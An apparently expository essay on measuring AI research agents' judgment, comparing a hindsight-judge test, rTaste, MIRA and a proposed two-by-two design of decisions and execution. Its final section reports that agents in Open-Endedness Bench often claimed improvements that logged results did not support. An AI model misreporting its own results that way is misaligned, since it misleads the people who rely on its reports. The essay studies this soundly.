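The test in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) used sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments where the researcher took a detour before the session got back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's step 51% of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview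 did so 64% of the time.

Anthropic warns that its test isn't a fair contest between models and people, because it deliberately chose moments where the human step could have been better. It uses the human step as a fixed baseline for comparing models over time, and calls the result an early signal. To check the judge, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time.

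The headline figure depends largely on which moments are sampled. If Mythos Preview also wins 20% of the moments where the human made a good move, it would win half of all comparisons in a sample with 68% detours, and fewer in a sample with more good human moves.

The judge knows every difficulty that followed the researcher's step but has to imagine what would have followed the model's, because nobody ran it. If a researcher chooses B and spends two days on a bug, a model's proposal of A will look better, even if B was the better direction and a more careful programmer would have finished it. The judge's preference also depends on who it imagines doing the work, and that person or agent is an unstated continuation policy.

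Anthropic's check shows that the judge doesn't simply prefer whatever a model proposes, but it doesn't rule out a judge that follows the recorded outcome, since such a judge would also rate the researcher lower on detours and higher on strong moves. An evaluator could test for this cheaply by hiding the outcome from a second judge and seeing how many verdicts change, or by running a random sample of the proposed steps and comparing the results with the judge's predictions.

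### Running every option with the same executors

In rTaste, Kanke tested every proposal. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, each working once alone and once as a team. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, ranked them, and predicted whether each result would pass a threshold they had set. Two fixed executors ran the experiments without seeing the rankings, so a model's weak coding didn't count against its ideas.

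Kanke deleted the submitted results and reran the evaluation on a new machine to avoid relying on an executor's own report. Three language models then audited each experiment. They judged whether it was faithful to the proposal and valid, rated its research value from 0 to 3, and ranked the five experiments in each set. An agent's choice counts as correct if the experiment it ranked first is the auditors' top choice.

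The experiment that the agent ranked first matched the auditors' favourite in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment that the agent wrote first worked about as well, with the ranking ahead by 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). The ranking therefore added little that Kanke could measure. This doesn't show that the agents have no judgment, because they may write their best idea first.

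The auditors' ratings are more useful here than the pass rate. In one case, four agents or teams tested the same idea about prediction errors, and reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth set it at 8 and failed. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still provided informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. A score based on passing would reward agents for choosing easy thresholds and for testing what they already expected to be true.

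Fixed executors still make mistakes. The auditors found 18% of the experiments implemented by Claude Opus 5.5 unsound, compared with 3% of those implemented by GPT-6.1 Sol. One executor usually handled all five experiments in a set, so the difference between executors shouldn't directly favour one option within a set. But if an executor's errors fall mainly on the hardest experiments, those experiments will score too low.

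The rollouts in rTaste also end after one small experiment, so the auditors' rating stands in for the value of whatever the experiment might lead to. rTaste therefore combines a fixed executor with hindsight judges. Measuring the whole branch requires someone to make the later decisions as well.

### Training only the choice of what to investigate

MIRA, the system Samanta and colleagues built, carries a project through many investigations and separates decisions from execution. At each step, a deciding model either ends the project or writes a work order with an objective, an approach and success criteria. A fresh executor carries out the order and records what it finds. Everything the executor does, however long it takes, counts as a consequence of the decision.

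Samanta and colleagues trained only the decisions and the forecasts of further progress, and left the executor unchanged. They used Qwen-27B for every role. The reward was the improvement on a lightweight test that the agent could use during the project, and a separate final test measured the results.

One version was trained on three kinds of task: finding formulas that fit data, discovering physical laws, and improving small neural networks. The number of formula problems solved rose from 50 to 63 out of 100. On the neural-network tasks, the trained version won 55 comparisons with the untrained one, only slightly more than the 50 expected if the two were equally good. On a fourth task, working out cause and effect in networks of variables, the number solved rose from 76 to 84 out of 100. The deciding model had not been trained to make decisions on that task, although its forecasting had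 been trained on it.

Training on a single kind of task was less reliable. The same method raised the number of formula problems solved to 60 but cut the number of cause-and-effect problems solved from 76 to 48. With a different training method and a separate forecasting model, the agent solved 84 cause-and-effect problems. Holding the executor fixed makes it easier to find the source of a gain, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent learns better judgment.

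Since the executor didn't change, the gains must come from the work orders and the decisions to stop. A work order contains both a direction and instructions, so the gains could come from better directions or from clearer instructions. A language model compared 400 pairs of runs, and the results are evidence of better directions. The share of runs with an experiment that distinguished competing ideas rose from 16.8% to 28.0%, and the share that kept trying small variants of an unproductive idea fell from 33.5% to 18.8%. Samanta and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove these changes caused the better results.

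MIRA's forecast of further progress assumes its present decisions and executor. The forecast is for the current state as a whole, so it can't rank two possible work orders, and an evaluator still has to try both to compare them. Samanta and colleagues add that a better executor may change which decisions are valuable, so a deciding model trained with a weak executor may learn to avoid B for the same reason that B scores lower under self-continuation.

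### A two-by-two design

An evaluator could use MIRA's division to measure separately what the earlier scores combine. After the fork, either the agent or a reference agent can make the later decisions, and either can execute them. The evaluator runs both branches under each of the four resulting continuation policies.

This invented case fits the earlier values. B's first version always gives a disappointing result, and whoever makes the decisions must recognise that the component needs more work and not drop it. The agent does this 25% of the time and the reference agent 87.5%. If the work continues, the agent's code is fully correct 40% of the time and the reference agent's 80%. B is worth 10 if the work continues and the code is fully correct. A needs no difficult decisions, so its value depends only on execution.

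| Later decisions | Execution | Value of A | Value of B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent | 1.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Agent | Reference | 1.9 | 2.0 | +0.1 |
| Reference | Agent | 1.8 | 3.5 | +1.7 |
| Reference | Reference | 1.9 | 7.0 | +5.1 |

The last column shows the effect of the choice at the fork. A is better only when the agent does everything itself. Replacing either its later decisions or its execution puts B ahead, though only narrowly when a better executor is the only change.

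The column for B gives the other effects. Better execution alone adds 1.0 and better decisions alone add 2.5, but replacing both adds 6.0. The remaining 2.5 is the *interaction*, the extra gain from having both:

7.0 − 3.5 − 2.0 + 1.0 = 2.5

Good code is wasted if the agent has already dropped the component, and a good decision is wasted if the code fails. Better execution therefore adds 1.0 when the agent makes the decisions and 3.5 when the reference agent does. The ratios are constant in this example. Better execution doubles B's value whichever agent makes the decisions, and better decisions multiply it by 3.5 whichever agent carries them out.

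A developer could use the table to decide what to improve first. Here, training the agent to judge a disappointing first result would help B more than training it to write better code. An evaluator comparing the initial choices of several agents should instead use the same row for every agent, one with a reference agent in both roles.

TasteVal corresponds to the second row, since the model under test keeps making the decisions and a fixed coding agent executes them. None of the studies above fills all four rows for the same fork, probably in part because doing so takes many rollouts. Estimating the interaction in this example with a standard error of half its size takes about 44 rollouts of B under each of the four policies, or 176 in total. The effect of better decisions with the reference executor is larger, so estimating it takes only about six rollouts under each of two policies. Spreading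 the rollouts over many similar forks would give average effects with fewer rollouts per fork.

The results also depend on where the evaluator draws the line between deciding and executing. The choice between patching and rewriting a component counts as a decision if the work order specifies it, but as execution if the order is only to "make the component work" and the executor has to choose. Work orders should therefore be equally detailed in all four rows. Even when the agent fills both roles, it should give its decisions as written orders to a fresh copy of itself, so that information lost in the handoff isn't counted as an effect of changing the executor.

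### When the work succeeds and the agent misreads the result

Dropping B after a disappointing test depends on reading the result correctly, and agents often fail at this even when their experiments run. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did all the engineering themselves but gave up their most ambitious targets early, after small tests. Kanke cites the study as evidence that agents are poor at judging when they have enough evidence, though it covered only two research questions, too few to show how common the problem is.

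*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on a larger scale, from 119 recorded runs on 12 tasks. A language model extracted what the agents wrote about each experiment, and a program checked every quotation against the record. For two groups of tasks, training a small language model faster and improving chip designs, the researchers could also compare the agents' conclusions with the logged results.

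| What the agent concluded | Truly improved, faster training | Truly improved, chip design |
|---|---|---|
| An improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| No stated conclusion | 3% | 31% |

"Truly improved" means the result beat the best one so far in that run. In the training task, the agents' conclusions were somewhat informative, but most of the claimed improvements were false. The loss differed more between two runs of the same configuration than it did after most changes to the configuration. In chip design, a claimed improvement was no more likely to be real than a result the agent hadn't commented on. Some claims may have meant an improvement over the previous version instead of the best one, and this comparison would count those as false.

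These errors affect what the agents do next. In the training task, 194 of the 324 follow-up experiments built on an improvement that wasn't real. An executor that runs all 324 perfectly can't recover the effort spent on those 194.

Shi and colleagues also found that a run's rank among runs of the same task had almost no correlation with its number of steps (0.03), but a correlation of 0.53 with the number of new ideas first tested in its second half. More capable models might both have more ideas and get better results. But when the same model ran a task twice, the better run still tested more new ideas in its second half in 11 of 16 pairs. That is too few pairs to be conclusive, though it is consistent with later decisions having an effect of their own.

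An evaluator can test for misread results by adding a condition to the two-by-two design. The agent makes the decisions and does the work as before, but a program repeats each important measurement with fresh random seeds and reports whether the difference exceeds the noise. Suppose this raises the agent's chance of continuing with B from 25% to 60%. B's value then rises from 1.0 to 2.4, above A's 1.8, without any change to the agent's code or the reference agent.
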